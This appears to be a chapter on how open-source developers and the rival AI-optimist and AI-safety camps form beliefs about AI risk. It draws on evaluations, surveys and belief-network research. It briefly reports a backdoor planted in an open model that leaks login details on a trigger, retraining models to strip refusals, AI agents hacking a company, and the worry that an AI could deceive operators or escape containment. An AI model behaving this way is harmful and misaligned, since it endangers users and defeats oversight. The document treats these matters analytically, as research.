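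Open-source developers also often see models fail. Community members complained that models were hard to install, that updates broke their tools, and that models with excellent benchmark scores couldn't do what they asked. These failures make it hard to imagine such software contributing to the collapse of civilisation. They are evidence about the models these developers use, but the best open models need specialised hardware, so people running models on laptops see only the weaker ones. Employees of the leading laboratories also see models fail every day, and many of them are still worried. No study seems to have tested whether using open models makes people less worried, so the evidence for this is anecdotal.

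### The developers who don't release

A developer who thinks a model is dangerous probably won't release it. Someone who asks only developers who have released models will therefore hear that release is safe, even if half of all developers disagree.

Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects for *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*. The developers' aims included giving more people access to AI, doing science in the open and supporting languages that existing models handle badly. Linåker and colleagues call earlier evidence about such motives "largely anecdotal", and their interviews improve on it. But the study did not include people who built a model and decided to keep it private, and nobody knows how many of them there are.

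This kind of selection also affects which models the world gets. Suppose ten companies each have a model that is too dangerous to publish, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

$$1-0.9^{10}\approx 65\%$$

When ten companies can each release a model, the most optimistic one decides for everyone whether it becomes public, because anyone can copy the model after a single release. This can happen even if all ten are careful and free of social pressure. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and two colleagues named this problem the unilateralist's curse.

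### Freedom to use software for any purpose

Free software developers call the right to run a program for any purpose "Freedom 0". Widder, Nafus and colleagues studied how this principle affects developers who dislike some uses of their software in *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (2022). They interviewed 11 people from an open-source project for making deepfakes, videos in which software replaces one person's face with another's.

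The project's leaders publicly opposed non-consensual pornography and banned people who asked for help making it. But they thought their open-source licence prevented them from doing more, and that it was too late to switch to a different one. Several participants believed someone else would have built the software anyway. One said blaming the project for a harmful video was like blaming a paint manufacturer for an offensive painting.

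They also thought it was pointless to add a filter, because users could remove it. One participant partly disagreed. He said people who want to make such videos usually care about the result, not how the software works, so a filter would stop many of them, though not very good programmers. Another developer sometimes learned of pornographic uses from crash reports. He tried not to notice, because the reports helped him improve the software.

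These developers seem to have come to treat a principle about licences as a limit on their own responsibility. But we can't tell from the interviews whether Freedom 0 produced their opinions or gave them a respectable defence of a project they already enjoyed. Outside pressure did change their behaviour. Google removed the project from its search results, and GitHub, which hosted its code, put the project behind a login page. A leader then adopted a code of conduct and helped to remove pornographic images from the project's discussions.

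Other open projects have accepted more restrictions. Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models, and the software company ServiceNow supported the BigCode project. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023) describes tools that let programmers decide whether BigCode could train its models on their code. The licence for BigCode's best-known model also forbids some harmful uses, which violates Freedom 0.

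Shanahan and Singler note that Nous Research, which builds open models, calls itself "The AI Accelerator Company". The slogan associates the company with e/acc, but it isn't evidence of how likely its staff think a catastrophe is.

### GPT-2 and the memory of a false alarm

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. It published only a small version at first because it feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. Newspapers reported that the model was too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. That August, two computer science graduates released their own copy. In November, OpenAI published the full model and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

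GPT-2 now looks primitive, which makes it a convenient example for anyone who wants to mock warnings about open models. But OpenAI hadn't predicted a catastrophe. It said it wasn't sure that withholding the model was right, and called the decision an experiment that might help laboratories handle more powerful systems later. Cheap machine-written spam did arrive a few years afterwards, with better models. The episode shows that a laboratory can overestimate the danger of a particular model, which is a reason to ask for evidence next time, but it provides little evidence about whether a model that can break into a company's network is safe to publish.

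Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, also tried to copy GPT-2. He planned to publish the result until people at OpenAI and elsewhere talked him out of it. A year later he co-founded EleutherAI, a research group known for its open models, and he has since become a prominent campaigner against the race to build superhuman AI. This single case shows that someone can favour releasing one model and fear another.

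### What a new model adds to existing tools

A more careful argument for open release concerns marginal risk, the extra danger a model creates beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to assess it, and *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps:

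1. Specify who might attack whom, and how.
2. Estimate the existing risk without open models.
3. Examine the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that releasing the weights adds to the risk.
5. Consider how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

For example, an open model might cause little extra fraud even though it can help a criminal write a convincing email that appears to come from a bank. The criminal could already copy a real bank email, and email providers block many fraudulent messages because of who sent them, however good the writing is.

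Kapoor and colleagues found that there was too little research to establish the marginal risk for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. This doesn't mean that the risk was small, though there was some evidence at the time that it was for biological weapons. In an exercise the RAND Corporation published in January 2024, teams planned imaginary biological attacks, some using only the internet and others also using a chatbot. The chatbot made no significant difference to how workable the plans were, but the exercise used chatbots from 2023.

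Marginal risk also depends on the starting point. If each open model is only slightly more useful to criminals than the last, every release looks harmless. Suppose each one increases the number of people able to carry out a particular attack by 10%. After 20 releases,

$$1.1^{20}\approx 6.7$$

times as many people can do it, although no developer added more than a tenth to the total.

A company that publishes an open model can fairly say that it has added almost no risk if the model is no better than its rivals' open models, but not if it is the most capable open model so far. Even if a competitor would soon have caught up, as the company may argue, a delay of a few months could give people time to fix the flaws that the model would help criminals find.

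### What three quiet years can show

Developers can also point out that people have been able to download capable language models for years and that none has caused a catastrophe. How reassuring this record should be is an open question.

Suppose one expert thinks open models have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, while another puts it at 1%. You initially consider both equally likely to be right, and then three years pass without a catastrophe. The probability that the more worried expert is right becomes

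$$\frac{0.9^3}{0.9^3+0.99^3}=\frac{0.729}{0.729+0.970}\approx 43\%$$

The chance that the worried expert is right has fallen only from 50% to 43%, because even she expected three quiet years to be more likely than not. On these assumptions, it would take 31 quiet years to bring the figure below 5%. The same three years would be much stronger evidence against a bolder prediction. If she had put the risk at 90% a year, the chance that she was right would have fallen to about 0.1%.

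The calculation assumes that the danger stays the same every year, but models keep improving. Suppose the worried expert thinks the danger begins only when a model can run a large cyberattack by itself, and no open model could do so in those three years. Then she also expected those years to be quiet, so the record would be almost no evidence of who was right.

Open-source AI also has a clean record only if you ignore smaller harms. Widder and colleagues cite a 2019 study finding that 96% of online deepfakes were non-consensual pornography. Many open-source deepfake tools grew out of an algorithm that an anonymous Reddit user posted. These harms show that people misuse open AI when it gives them something they want, though they don't show that open models will cause a catastrophe.

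### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public estimate of how far open models trail closed ones at hacking. The paper covers two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

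On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack took 32 steps and would have taken a human expert about 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was released seven months before it and wasn't among the best at hacking, so the headline estimate understates how far DeepSeek lagged on this test.

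The simulated networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack, and the results don't cover biology or other dangers. But AISI didn't try hard to get the best performance from the open models and thinks it may have slightly underestimated them. It also warns that the estimate can't be used to predict whether open models will soon match the large advance that two closed models made in April 2026.

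British and American government institutes later tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it did better than GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models. Its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks.

AISI has no model to sell, so its results are easier to trust than some others. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review report, says that Anthropic has called the newer GLM-5.3 a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. Jensen Huang of Nvidia wants America to develop more open models, and his company sells the chips that run them.

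Developers of closed models can watch for misuse and ban customers, but once a model is public, nobody can monitor every copy, and users can often retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by researchers at EleutherAI, AISI and elsewhere, tests a safeguard that removes text about dangerous biology from the training data, so that models never learn it. The resulting models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as models withstood with the best safeguards added after training.

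Filtering has limits, because someone with enough computing power could train a model further, or could find the missing information elsewhere and give it to the model. It would also be hard to remove hacking skills without making a model worse at ordinary programming. *Deep Ignorance* still calls managing the risks of open models "fundamentally challenging". But EleutherAI's part in the work is good evidence that people can both be committed to open models and take their dangers seriously.

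Microsoft and Nvidia published guidance in October 2026 for organisations that run open models. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports their view that openness alone doesn't determine how risky a system is, and that whoever runs a model may have to supply the safeguards. While a bank can follow this advice, criminals who run open models have no reason to add safeguards.

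### What openness is good for

Free software developers have long argued that open code is safer because anyone can inspect it. One member of the deepfake project recalled a closed program that secretly used its users' computers to mine cryptocurrency. A programmer could have found this by reading the source code. A model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read in the same way. Help Net Security reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in one of Alibaba's open models, using a public dataset and a rented chip. A trigger made the model reveal a project's login details. The researchers thought that almost none of a company's usual security tools would detect this.

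Repairs also work differently. When a company fixes a flaw in its own web server, the server becomes harder to attack, but an attacker can keep using an old model after its developer publishes a safer version.

Openness still helps researchers, who can examine a model's internal workings, test how easily its safeguards can be removed and check its maker's claims without asking permission. Some of AISI's safety research needs access to weights. Open models can also help defenders. In Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*, a technology executive says that Hugging Face used them against the OpenAI agents that attacked it in July 2026, because it couldn't get access to sufficiently capable closed models.

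Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a few companies from gaining too much power. A company that controls the best AI could raise its prices, cut off customers or decide which questions people may ask. Open models give those customers an alternative. But they don't let everyone build an equally good model, because training one from scratch is extremely expensive. By one count, 1% of the models on Hugging Face account for 99% of the downloads.

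Someone can value these benefits and still worry about the risks. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, acknowledges that users can often remove a model's safeguards, but notes that most of the capable open models are Chinese. He wants the United States to build safer ones rather than leave the field to China. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* goes further, calling it misguided to think that open models are inherently dangerous. It considers government restrictions a greater threat at present because they could harm innovation and liberty. A person who cares enough about liberty could support release without believing it is safe, because they think it is worth the danger.

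### Where approval may replace evidence

Members of r/LocalLLaMA are good at testing some claims. When someone posts an impressive benchmark result, others ask about missing tests and report tasks the model failed. Lee and colleagues don't describe members testing claims about misuse this way. This may be partly because members can easily check at home whether a model can write a program, but not whether it would help a stranger commit a crime.

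Members also thank people who share useful work. The makers of a voice assistant and of PocketPal, an app for running models on a phone, decided to publish their code after other members encouraged them. Approval therefore seems to affect what people release, at least when the work is harmless. It is unknown whether approval also affects how dangerous they think a model is.

Developers have good evidence that the open models of 2023 and 2024 didn't cause a catastrophe, and that some warnings were based on little evidence of extra harm. They have much weaker evidence that releasing models will stay safe as models improve. The claims that bad actors will always exist and that somebody else would release the model anyway seem to be held more for social reasons, because developers can repeat them about any model, however dangerous, and those who rely on them have no reason to read AISI's next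 set of results.

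## How to tell sorting, conformity and shared evidence apart

It is hard to tell whether open-source developers think release is safe because their peers approve of that view or because of their own experience. The same problem arises with investors' group chats and party politics. To separate these causes, a researcher needs measurements that apply to both the techno-optimist network and the AI safety community.

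### Constraint

*The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) uses "constraint" to mean how well one of a person's opinions predicts the others. If you learn that a stranger opposes all regulation of AI and can then guess what she thinks about open-weight models, jobs and China, her opinions are highly constrained. Researchers estimate constraint by asking many people the same questions and calculating the correlation between answers to different questions. A correlation of 0 means one answer doesn't help predict the other, and a correlation of 1 or −1 means one predicts the other perfectly.

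Converse compared candidates for the US Congress in 1958 with ordinary Americans. The average coefficient (similar to a correlation) between opinions on pairs of domestic issues was 0.53 among the candidates and 0.23 among the public. Members of the public who wanted more welfare services even tended to be keener on cutting taxes. If opinions about AI follow the same pattern, Andreessen's essays are a poor guide to what most people with an e/acc tag believe, and essays on LessWrong are a poor guide to what most people who signed the pause letter believe.

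Converse thought logic explained little about which beliefs go together. His example was the Shakers, a celibate sect who dressed plainly and withdrew from the world, but who loved labour-saving machines and built an early washing machine. He thought very few people fit such ideas together themselves. Everyone else receives them in "packages", and many learn which beliefs go together without learning why. But he also noted that people in the same social position may share interests and information, which could make their opinions match too.

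More recently, sociologists have drawn opinions as points in a network and joined them with lines that represent their correlations. Boutyline (2017), in *Theories and Methods for a Cognitive Macro-Sociology of Culture*, includes a chapter written with Stephen Vaisey that defines a belief's total constraint as

$$C_i=\sum_{j\neq i}|r_{ij}|$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between beliefs $i$ and $j$, and the vertical bars remove any minus sign. With seven beliefs, each total lies between 0 and 6, and a belief with a high total is a good predictor of the rest. Boutyline and Vaisey also used a more elaborate measure, which can find a central belief even when others derive from it in several steps. In an American election survey from 2000, the central belief was whether people called themselves liberal or conservative.

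### A correlation that nobody's reasoning produced

Suppose there are two camps of equal size. In one, 80% of members believe that AI won't take over and 80% believe that displaced workers will find new jobs. In the other, 20% hold each belief. Within each camp the two beliefs are independent, so knowing a member's view on takeover doesn't help you guess her view on jobs.

In the first camp, 64% of members hold both beliefs, and in the second, 4% do. Overall, 34% of people hold both and half hold each one, so the correlation across everyone is

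$$\frac{0.34-0.5\times0.5}{0.5\times0.5}=\frac{0.09}{0.25}=0.36$$

Within each camp, belief in A and belief in B are uncorrelated. A pollster who ignored the camps would find that 68% of people who believe A also believe B, compared with 32% of those who don't believe A, and might conclude that people infer one belief from the other. But this overall correlation of 0.36 comes only from the difference between the camps. The camps may differ because optimists chose the first one, because newcomers adopted its opinions, or because its members saw different evidence.

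Drawing a network doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the camps split 80–20 in this way on seven beliefs, and the pollster adds each person's camp as an eighth point. Camp has a correlation of 0.6 with every belief, so its correlations add up to 4.2, while each belief's add up to only 2.76. Camp therefore ends up at the centre, as political identity did in Boutyline and Vaisey's network. This would happen whether people took their opinions from their camp or picked the camp that suited their opinions. Boutyline and Vaisey think people use political identity to decide what else to believe, and they may be right, but its central position in the network doesn't establish that.

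DellaPosta (2020), in *Pluralistic Collapse*, used belief networks to argue that Americans' opinions merged into fewer and larger packages between 1972 and 2016. He warns that beliefs can be correlated across a population without being connected in any one person's mind, and that finding the causes requires experiments and other methods.

A survey of AI experts shows how much pooling different groups can matter. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports 111 responses, mostly from academics, to a survey emailed to 1,090 people. It found two clusters of correlated beliefs, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. But about 9% of respondents were AI safety researchers, whose answers differed sharply from the others'. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, their average rating of the statement that we can always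 turn off badly behaved AIs was 1.3, compared with 2.9 among academics. They were also much less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks.

Field's averages imply that this gap alone would produce a correlation of about 0.15 between those two statements, even if the answers were unrelated among safety researchers and among everyone else. He drew a link only where the correlation was at least 0.25, so the mix of professions probably explains only part of his pattern. A division he didn't ask about, such as whom people follow online, could explain more of it.

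Researchers should therefore calculate correlations within each camp as well as across both. Boutyline and Vaisey did a similar check on 44 subgroups of Americans and found that opinions were more tightly connected in some than in others, but generally organised around the same ideas. A low correlation within a camp doesn't prove that its members think for themselves. If every member held all seven beliefs, there would be no differences to correlate, so researchers also need to report how many members hold each belief.

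A researcher must first decide who belongs to which camp. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) objects to dividing people into those who worry about present harms, such as discrimination, and those who worry about extinction, and argues that many people fit neither description. The same is surely true of optimists and pessimists, so it would be safer to let people name their own camp, or none, and to keep the unaffiliated for comparison. The paper also uses "sorting" to mean that opinions line up into exclusive groups, which can happen without anyone joining or leaving a group.

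### Why watching friends isn't enough

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) begins with a question parents ask: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? An imaginary child, Ian, might follow his friend Joey because Joey inspired him. They might instead have become friends because both enjoy danger. Or the bridge might be falling down, which would make jumping sensible. These explanations correspond roughly to conformity, sorting and shared evidence.

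Shalizi and Thomas prove that if an unrecorded trait affects both whom people befriend and what they do, a researcher generally can't use observation alone to separate friends' influence on each other from their earlier similarity. She could separate the two if she recorded every trait that affects friendship, or every trait that affects behaviour. For opinions about AI, those traits might include trust in government, appetite for risk and fondness for science fiction, and she could never be sure her list was complete.

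Asking people what they thought beforehand isn't enough to separate sorting from conformity. Ogburn (2017), in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, imagines two injured runners, Pat and Lee, who become friends because neither can exercise. Pat gains weight, and some months later so does Lee. Knowing their earlier weights wouldn't show that the injuries caused both changes. Similarly, two programmers with the same p(doom) might become friends because they distrust the government. When politicians propose AI laws, one becomes an outspoken optimist in March and the other in June. The first seems to have persuaded the second, but their shared distrust of the government may have changed both their minds.

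The three explanations do make different predictions, though each requires a particular kind of data.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | People agree with the group before they join | Opinions recorded before first contact, and the opinions of people who leave |
| Conformity | Newcomers' opinions grow closer to the group's | Repeated answers from the same people, including those who leave |
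| Conformity | Beliefs shift when people learn a leader's view | Answers to one claim with and without the leader's name |
| Conformity | Public answers are more uniform than private ones | Signed and anonymous answers from comparable people |
| Shared evidence | People in both camps respond alike to the same news | Estimates from just before and just after the news |
| Shared evidence | Agreement is strong only on logically linked questions | Answers to linked and unlinked questions |

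Sorting or shared evidence alone would not predict the patterns listed for conformity. In practice, though, causes other than conformity can produce patterns that look like each of them.

### Following newcomers

The e/acc community could change a person's mind before she officially joins it. If she has spent a year reading e/acc posts and laughing at the jokes, she may already agree with the group on the day she adds the tag, and so be mistaken for a clear case of sorting. This is probably the most common false positive for sorting.

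Departures can make sorting look like conformity. Suppose 100 people join a group, and 60 of them think AI takeover is unlikely. Over the next year, 20 of the 40 who disagree leave. The share who think takeover is unlikely rises to 75% (60 of 80), although nobody has changed their mind. A researcher who surveyed only current members might report conformity.

A researcher could avoid both errors by questioning the same panel of newcomers repeatedly, if she started early enough. She could recruit computer science students who had barely heard of either camp and ask about their opinions and reading habits every three months, continuing after they joined or left a group. She would then know how much of a group's agreement came from people joining, people leaving and members changing their opinions.

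To find out why people changed, she would need to randomise who joins a group. If a discussion group has more applicants than places, she could, with the organisers' permission, use a lottery to decide who joins, who gets only the reading list, and who gets nothing until the study ends. If the readers changed as much as those who attended, the material was probably responsible. If only those who attended changed, being in the group mattered, though they may also have heard good arguments that weren't on the list. The study should include an e/acc group and an AI safety group, and ask the same questions in both.

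### Names and signatures

A researcher could adapt the cue-taking experiments on American voters to the two camps. She could show members of both camps short claims that Andreessen and Eliezer Yudkowsky have made, and tell a random half of the participants who made each claim. Because the claims are real, she wouldn't have to deceive anyone.

Reasonable trust in an expert is the main false positive here. Yudkowsky has thought about AI risk for decades, so a reader who takes his word about a technical term may only be saving time. The researcher could add a version that attributes the claim to an unnamed person with the same experience. If the famous name changed people's views more than the description did, expertise would be a less convincing explanation. She could also include claims outside the leader's field, where he probably knows no more than his readers do.

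Comparing anonymous forecasts with named ones would help a researcher detect pressure on what people say. She could pay members for accurate forecasts of events within a year. She would tell a random half that their community would see their forecasts next to their names, and let the others answer anonymously.

If the signed forecasts were more alike, members might be hiding their doubts. But people may also take less care when their answers can't embarrass them, and careless answers vary more. The payments help distinguish these explanations. If the anonymous forecasts were more varied and less accurate, carelessness would be a plausible explanation, but if they were at least as accurate, hidden disagreement would be more likely. Many e/accs post under pseudonyms, so their "signed" forecasts should use the pseudonym their followers know.

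### Reacting to news

People who share evidence should change their odds by the same factor when they see a new result, even if their estimates move by different numbers of percentage points. Suppose a test produces a result that is twice as likely if AI is dangerous as if it isn't. That should double each person's odds of danger, which moves someone who began at 50% to about 67% and an optimist who began at 1% to about 2%. A researcher who compared percentage points would wrongly conclude that the optimist had ignored the result.

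Real events are hard to use as tests because they affect people in several ways at once. Coppock and Green (2020), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, call them "compound treatments". When OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had hacked another company, people learned something about AI, but many also saw their favourite writers' reactions. If two members of a camp became more worried that week, they may have judged the facts the same way or adopted the same writer's view.

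A better test would be to show people a new result before anyone famous has commented on it, choosing at random who sees it first. Field used a simpler version in his survey, giving each expert one of four readings at random and asking for their opinions before and after. Three readings warned about technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. A test of both camps would also need a good argument for optimism, since people who respond fairly to evidence should be willing to change their views in either direction.

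### Changing one belief and watching the others

If people reason from evidence, changing one belief should change others that depend on it. For example, new worries about misuse should make someone less keen on open release, but shouldn't change her opinion about jobs.

Coppock and Green looked for such effects in American politics. They randomly gave people newspaper opinion pieces that criticised the government on subjects such as railways, taxes and veterans' healthcare. The pieces clearly changed opinions on their own subjects in 39 of 48 tests. On the other subjects, only nine of 144 tests found a significant effect, and none remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

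One of their samples consisted of congressional staff, journalists and other people who followed politics closely. Their opinions on different subjects were more strongly correlated than the public's, but changing one still didn't change the others. So if an e/acc changes her mind about misuse but not about open release, she isn't necessarily conforming. Like nearly everyone else, she may just not have thought about the connection.

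Consistent opinions aren't proof of independent reasoning. Coppock and Green suggest that political insiders are consistent because critics attack them when they contradict themselves. In a small experiment, they reminded some people who wanted a smaller government that they also wanted more spending on education. These people then favoured less spending on other things than similar people who had received no reminder. The experiment found no clear effect among people who wanted a larger government. A community that criticises its members for contradicting themselves could therefore produce consistent beliefs through social pressure.

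To test this, a researcher could give members of both camps a strong argument about misuse, then ask a random subset to explain how misuse and open release are connected before they answer further questions. People who worked out the connection themselves should find this easy. Those who received both beliefs as a package, in Converse's sense, might know that their camp supports open release but be unable to say what would make it unsafe.

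### What equal scores would mean

Even if these studies found exactly as much conformity among optimists as in the AI safety community, that would not show that both are equally wrong or that the truth lies halfway between them.

Suppose newcomers to both camps start by putting the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. Social pressure then halves the odds in one camp and doubles them in the other, so the optimists end up at about 5% and the pessimists at about 18%. Both camps have the same conformity score, but either could have reached the right answer by conforming, depending on whether a careful reading of all the evidence supports 5% or 18%. We can't tell from the studies which estimate is right, because they measure how people respond to one another, not how AI behaves.

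Conformity does make a headcount less valuable, and Ogburn shows how to calculate by how much. If $n$ people estimate a risk, and the correlation between any two people's errors is $\rho$, the number of independent people they are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of only 0.1, the average of a hundred people gives about as much information as the average of 9.2 independent people. For a thousand people, the equivalent is about 9.9.

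## What surveys and debates show about the two camps

To measure conformity properly, researchers would have to follow newcomers to both camps and repeatedly ask them what they think. Researchers have instead surveyed AI experts and effective altruists, analyzed podcast guests' arguments, and paid people who disagree about extinction to discuss it for two months. None of them set out to study people who call themselves e/accs, so their results are more informative about the AI safety community than about its opponents.

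### What AI experts believe

Field's survey looks like a comparison of the two camps because its experts fall into clusters that see AI as either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. Field asked respondents how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57.

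Some of these averages come from very few people. All nine averages that Field gives for safety researchers are whole numbers of sevenths (1.57 is 11/7, for example), so they probably come from seven people. If one of the seven had answered "strongly agree" instead of "strongly disagree", that average would have been 2.14. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, where they may have read the same things and talked to one another. By the same arithmetic, the industry averages probably come from about 14 people, and the small gap between them and the academics could easily be due to chance. The gap between the safety researchers and everyone else is probably too large to be due to chance.

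The respondents who were less worried about catastrophe didn't hold all the techno-optimist beliefs. People in industry were the most likely to think that others overstate the risks, but also the least likely to think that safety work often wastes time. They averaged 1.86 on the question about wasted time, slightly below safety researchers. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

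Many academics may have been calm because they didn't expect AI to become very powerful soon. They averaged 2.40 on whether existing methods can produce AGI, compared with 3.57 for safety researchers. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Andreessen and Jezos expect AI to transform the world, so they are closer to their opponents than to these academics on how powerful AI will become.

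Some opinions did go together in a way that makes sense, since people who think AI can be shut down have less reason to delay AGI. Respondents who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 on whether we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, while those who never wanted it averaged 1.8.

Field suspects that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the safety research. For instance, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Experts who knew more about it were less likely to think that people overstate the risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in their answers. The contrast was sharper for scalable oversight, which means keeping control of AI systems as they become more capable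 than people. Among those who knew the term well, 15% thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

Not knowing AI safety terms might make people less worried, but worry might also lead people to learn the terms. A student who fears AI has a good reason to learn them, and one who joins a safety fellowship will hear them whether or not the safety arguments are sound. The most worried respondents also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so an optimist could reverse Field's explanation and say that people fear AI because they don't know how it works.

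If ignorance were the main cause, a clear explanation of the danger should have made people more worried. After the experts read their randomly assigned passages, their answers moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got that far, about 22 for each of the four passages. Field thinks some respondents may have been defensive. That's possible, but an expert who has thought about AI for years also has good reason not to change her mind over one short passage.

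### Where podcast guests' arguments part ways

People can disagree about AI because they expect different things to happen or because they want different things. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines which is more common, using nearly every episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Language models summarised what each guest said about AI's effects, broke the arguments into conclusions and premises, and labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement. They also filled in premises that guests seemed to have left unsaid.

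The researchers then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different guest, even if the two guests had never met. The models classified 82% of the 9,182 pairs as contradictory. In these pairs, they looked for root disagreements, which don't depend on any other disagreement.

For example, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, told Fridman that AI will improve gradually, so engineers can add safeguards along the way. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. The models identified seven disagreements between the two men, including three root disagreements. The first was whether AI will develop gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and four of the other disagreements depended on the answer. The other two roots were whether good AIs could stop bad ones in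 time, and whether people's past success in countering new technologies is relevant to a disaster that allows no second chance.

The two columns for each subject in this table would match if guests were equally likely to disagree about every kind of premise. Definitions account for most of the remainder.

| Kind of claim | Existential risk: premises | Existential risk: root disagreements | Jobs: premises | Jobs: root disagreements |
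|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

Guests therefore disagreed unusually often about what AI will do, and less often than expected about what would be good. By contrast, about a third of their disagreements about AI companions concerned values, such as whether a relationship with a machine could be as good as one with a person, but there were too few of these disagreements to be sure that this share was unusually high.

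The share of factual disagreements could be small because each guest mentions only the facts that suit her. Suppose an optimist points out that earlier machines created many new jobs, and a pessimist points out that those machines couldn't write reports. Both are right, so the models would record no disagreement about facts, even though the two guests rely on different ones.

Koçak and colleagues also compared Andreessen with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Andreessen argued that claims about AI destroying humanity are extraordinary and, because nobody can test them, closer to religion than to science. Yudkowsky said the critical moment comes when an AI can deceive its operators or talk its way out of containment. If he is right, an AI could pass every test until it was too late, and waiting for the decisive test Andreessen demands would be dangerous. But it is also hard to find evidence against a theory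 that predicts good behaviour right up to the disaster, so Andreessen's complaint has some force. They could make progress by agreeing on what a less capable AI would do if Yudkowsky were right.

Pessimists in the study may also have repeated one another more than optimists did. The models grouped arguments that relied on the same chain of causes, which Koçak and colleagues call a mechanism. For existential risk, 87 optimistic conclusions relied on 38 mechanisms, or about 2.3 conclusions per mechanism, while 106 pessimistic conclusions relied on 32, or about 3.3 per mechanism. Twelve guests gave versions of the same pessimistic story, in which a superintelligence pursues goals that leave no place for people. Ten of the optimists argued that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future.

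The pessimists may have repeated one another's arguments more because they copied each other or because they had recognised the best argument. The variety in the optimists' arguments is just as hard to interpret. The counts also depend on how finely the models divided the arguments and on whom Fridman invited. His guests included Andreessen and Guillaume Verdon, but the study doesn't compare e/accs with optimists outside the movement, such as LeCun.

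Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. But they compared the arguments with summaries written by language models, and didn't check the later step, in which the models compared guests with one another. For that step, two models worked separately and a third made the final decision. On existential risk, the first two both found about 74% of the final disagreements, and both traced about 60% to exactly the same premises. The broad pattern is therefore more trustworthy than any single comparison.

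Koçak and colleagues say they make no claim about why guests argue as they do, so their results can't distinguish conformity from shared evidence.

### Two months of talking to the other side

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, mostly up to two years ahead. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) funded the project, and its staff recommended many of the worried participants.

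Over eight weeks, participants read background material and argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the typical worried participant.

At the start of the project, the median sceptic put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1%, and the median worried participant put it at 25%. "Existential catastrophe" meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Six of the worried participants had lowered their estimates and none had raised them, but the sceptics' arguments don't explain much of the change. Three of the six said governments and the public had started to take AI more seriously. GPT-4 had come out shortly before the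 project began.

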